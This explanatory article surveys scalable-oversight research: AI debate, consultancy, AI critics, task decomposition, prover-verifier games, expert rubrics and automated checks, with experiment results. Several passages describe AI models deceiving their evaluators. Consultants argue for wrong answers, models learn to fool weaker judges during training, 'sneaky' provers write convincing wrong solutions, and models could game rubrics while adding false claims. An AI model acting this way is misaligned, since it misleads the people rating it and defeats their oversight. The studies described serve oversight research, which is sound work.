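A layperson who sees quotations from a drug reference can still miss what the quotations leave out. Another AI could look for these omissions by arguing against the answer or listing its faults. An expert could instead split the question into parts that can be checked without knowing pharmacology. Researchers call the study of such methods scalable oversight, which means supervising an AI on questions that the supervisor could not answer alone.

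### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. It usually runs like this:

1. A judge reads a question and two possible answers.
2. Two equally capable debaters, often copies of the same AI, each write an opening argument for one of the answers.
3. For a few rounds, each debater reads the other's argument and attacks it.
4. The judge decides which answer is right.

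If a developer trains the debaters, it rewards the winner. Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. For example, if one AI claimed that ibuprofen and a second drug cannot interact, its opponent could quote a warning about the kidneys, which the first AI would then have to explain away.

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The AI argues for the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the model defends false answers as readily as true ones. Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because chatbots are often right more than half the time and raters of preference data already see two competing answers. For those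 raters, a fairer control would be two opposing arguments with no replies.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. Their 19 participants, mostly students from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could read the whole science-fiction story, while judges saw only the arguments and short quotations, which the software verified as exact.

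Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter, and on average they revealed only 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. An opponent is most useful when the model can argue well for a wrong answer, which GPT-4 did poorly. As a consultant for the wrong answer, it fooled judges only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

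Judges made about 25 mistakes with human debaters and about 25 with human consultants. In half of the consultancy mistakes, the judge never got a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. In 46% of the debate mistakes, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument. Better debaters should miss important evidence less often, but they can't stop judges from overlooking clear arguments.

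AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second step chose the most persuasive. Human judges who could not see the story were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% without help. The debate result was close to the score of people who had read the story, who got about 89% on a slightly harder set of questions. Judges were at least 75% confident on about two thirds of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. A developer could send the other questions to an expert.

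Khan and colleagues also found, using language models as judges, that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This matters because training tends to make arguments more persuasive whether or not they are true. But the debaters had a tool that marked genuine quotations, and the judges were told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story.

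### Debates without a hidden text

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges. Debate beat having the judge answer the question directly when the debaters held a text the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics and code. A chatbot that answers a medical question doesn't hold such a text. It may know more than the rater, but the rater has no text to check that knowledge against.

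An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues comes close to the fairer control. They had 192 people answer questions on law, medicine and Lojban with help from a chatbot that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before questioning it. That group answered 73% of questions correctly and the other group 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading both arguments helped on questions the chatbot got wrong, but neither group was more accurate overall than the chatbot.

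Two later studies tested people who already held beliefs about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The AI debaters could cite reference sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was under 5 points and not statistically significant. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer talked judges out of a right one about half the time.

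*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debaters who had no extra text, only the knowledge of a strong model. The questions concerned little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.03) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. However, the debate group started ten points lower, so part of its rise may be recovery from a starting score that was low by chance. With roughly 90 and 80 people in the groups, chance could also explain the gap between their final scores. Combining several judges' verdicts by weighted vote brought accuracy to 65.3%, but letting judges discuss the debate added nothing.

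| Experiment | Debaters | Their extra information | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | A story | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | A story | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | A story | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reference sources | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 58% | 49% |

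Debate scored about ten points higher than consultancy in four of the five comparisons. Accuracy was highest where the debaters could quote a story and lowest where they had nothing to quote. The experiments differ in many other ways, so the table can't show that the lack of text to quote caused the lower scores.

Debate can also fail when the judge can't read the text being debated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story that only the debaters had read. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, include logical fallacies or anchor the reader to an early claim. This moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

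Judges named the real culprit only about half the time. In the two-weight formula, that corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.1 on being right and 0.35 on rhetoric. These figures are pessimistic because the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty, and kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge. Judges did much better when the truthful side spoke first (63% against 41%). But each of the four stories used only one speaking order, so the gap may exist only because some stories were harder than others.

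### Using debate to train a model

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate makes it harder for a model to exploit its judge during training. A Gemini model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged them. When the judge read only the solutions, the stronger model learned to fool it, so rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. In the debate version, the stronger model also acted as a critic that argued against each solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

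That peak was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded answers that matched an answer key. Debate's larger benefit was stability, which matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall. Debate needed a word limit to work. In early runs, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time. A 150-word limit stopped this but sometimes left too little room for a clear explanation.

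No people judged, but the weaker model was in much the same position as a non-expert rater. This result is the most direct evidence so far that an opponent can limit the kind of damage Wen and colleagues found.

### AI critics

A critic lists faults in an answer, as one side of a debate would, but nobody defends the answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find faults in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, and others saw eight criticisms written by a model. Some summaries contained a hard-to-spot flaw planted by their writers. People found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's help.

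The people who wrote these misleading summaries also checked whether each criticism was valid. The valid share was about the same without help (73%) as with it (71%). But people made more criticisms with help, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. People edited only 15% of the model's criticisms that they used. They may have deferred to the model, or they may have agreed with it, since most of the criticisms were valid.

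*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared AI critics with programmers from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT. Both reviewed code in which other contractors had hidden bugs. The programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but the critics caught more of the hidden bugs. The critics also reported more bugs that did not exist. Programmers working with a critic wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did by itself, but more than unaided programmers.

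These programmers often deleted the critic's comments instead of deferring to them, and about as often kept them unchanged. But they could read the code, and a layperson could not check a complaint about kidney function in the same way. When a question is beyond a rater's knowledge, the rater may follow a critic's reasoning too readily, as raters did with the AI verdicts in the experiments by Jain and colleagues.

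McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person saw its comments and marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critic, second raters did this 6% of the time. The comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had picked out. It also doesn't show how many of the critic's complaints were correct and how many were merely persuasive.

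False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 80% of its objections are justified, but if one answer in ten is wrong, only 31% are. In the second case, a rater who trusted every objection would reject more right answers than wrong ones. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on labels from raters with critics produces a better model, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

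### Smaller questions and indirect labels

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer from the rater and ask smaller questions that together answer the main question. To judge whether ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril, a layperson could check whether a drug reference lists ibuprofen among lisinopril's interactions, and whether the entry mentions the kidneys.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares these approaches on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people its top two answers made them much more accurate when the AI was right, but gave no real benefit when it was wrong. People who answered smaller questions without seeing the AI's answers did not show this pattern. They seem to have relied on the AI less, though that alone does not make their answers more accurate.

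Splitting a task can also add errors. If a verdict depends on five steps and a rater gets each right 90% of the time, all five will be right only 59% of the time. Someone also has to choose the steps, and a layperson judging a medical answer wouldn't know to ask about the kidneys.

Indirect labelling avoids some of this by using a computer to choose the question. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) describes APEL, a system for labelling database queries. If a user asks how old the youngest person is, a language model writes several candidate queries, and the system finds a small database on which they give different results, such as 19 and 23. A person who has never written code reads the question and the database, then chooses the correct number. That choice counts as evidence for the queries that returned that number.

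The non-programmer's judgement is reliable here because it concerns what the program does, which anyone can see, rather than how it works. The method fails if none of the candidates is right or if the rater misreads the question. It also works only for answers that can be run. Medical advice has no output to compare, and nobody would test two replies on patients to find out which one is harmful.

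### Answers written for hurried readers

Developers can also train the model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model to write solutions that the verifier would accept. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards only if those solutions were correct, and in the "sneaky" role only if they were wrong. Repeating this training made the verifier harder to fool and the helpful solutions easier to follow.

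The effect carried over to people with little time. As the model's training went on, they became more accurate at checking helpful solutions but less accurate at checking sneaky ones, so the same procedure produced both clearer explanations and more convincing deceptions. The procedure also relied on known correct answers, so it can't be applied directly to questions without an answer key. A model trained this way might still write more clearly on such questions, but that would need to be tested separately.

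Training a model for clarity tends to reduce its accuracy somewhat, because it has to learn to solve problems and write clearly at the same time. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the model that solves the problem unchanged and training a second one to rewrite its solutions so they are easy to check. This made solutions more readable without reducing accuracy, but the paper includes no study with human readers.

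Making a model clearer can be worthwhile even if it becomes less accurate. If a model is right 90% of the time and readers accept 60% of its errors, 6% of its answers are both wrong and believed. If a clearer model is right 85% of the time and readers accept 30% of its errors, that share falls to 4.5%.

### Rubrics that experts write and others apply

An expert can also do the difficult part in advance. For OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of AI answers to health questions, physicians wrote criteria for individual conversations. Answers gain points for meeting the criteria and lose points for harmful content. A language model checks which criteria each answer meets. Developers can use these kinds of scores as a training reward.

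A pharmacist's rubric for the ibuprofen question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can harm the kidneys | +5 |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor first | +3 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +2 |
| States that the two drugs cannot interact | −8 |

The short reply would score 10 and the long one −8. A layperson could award these points without knowing which reply is right, and would give none for headings or a friendly opening. Expert time is expensive, but one rubric can be used to grade thousands of answers to the same question.

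Rubrics work less well when an answer contains an error the expert did not foresee. If the long reply recommended a dangerous dose, this rubric would not penalise it. A model in training could also learn to mention everything on the list while adding false claims that the rubric does not cover. Vague criteria, such as "explains the risk accurately", leave the difficult judgement to the person or model applying them.

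A rubric also cannot settle a disagreement between experts. If one of the three psychiatrists who scored mental-health replies wrote the rubric alone, the labels would be more consistent, but only because they followed that psychiatrist's view of a good reply.

### Rewards that need no reader

In some fields, a computer can replace the rater by running checks that confident wording doesn't affect. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. A proof checker such as Lean checks that every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language follows from the rules.

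People still have to decide what to check. A program can pass every test and fail on an input nobody thought of. When Wen and colleagues based the reward for programs on only the two easiest tests, wrong programs became more convincing to human judges. A proof checker establishes that a formal statement is true, but someone who knows the subject has to confirm that the statement matches the original question. Answer keys are even weaker checks, because faulty reasoning can lead to a correct final answer.

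Kenton and colleagues (2026) list tasks for which no such check exists, including summaries of long documents, open-ended research and choices between competing values. Most medical and legal advice can't be checked this way either. A program could check whether a database lists an interaction between two drugs, but not whether a reply gives a particular patient the right warning in words the patient will understand.

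### Choosing a protocol

| Protocol | What the non-expert must still judge | Best human evidence | Known way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Which side's evidence answers the question | Khan and colleagues: 88% right, against 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided | Rhetoric sways judges; the honest side omits key evidence |
| AI critic | Whether each complaint is justified | Saunders and colleagues: 45% of planted flaws found, against 27% | Convincing complaints about correct answers |
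| Smaller questions and indirect labels | Each small question, or which output is right | *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*: less sign of overreliance | Missing steps; errors that add up; no right candidate |
| Answers trained to be checkable | Whether each step follows | Kirchner and colleagues: hurried readers checked helpful solutions more accurately | Readers got worse at catching deliberately deceptive solutions |
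| Expert rubric | Whether the answer meets each criterion | Mixed: psychiatrists with a shared guide still disagreed | Errors that the expert did not foresee |
| Tests and proof checkers | Nothing in the answer itself | None needed for the check | Tests or formal statements that miss the point of the question |

A pharmacist's rubric is probably the best value for a question that many patients will ask, like the one about ibuprofen. Debate suits unusual questions that have no rubric, if the debaters can quote sources the rater has reason to trust. If a developer can afford only a critic, the critic should criticise both answers in a pair, so that its false alarms do not always count against the same one.

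All protocols with a human judge struggle when the deciding fact is not written anywhere the judge can look. Khan and colleagues point out that stronger models may contain knowledge that is hard to cite and hard to verify with any tool. Two AIs could debate such a fact for many rounds, and a layperson would still have to choose between them by how they write.
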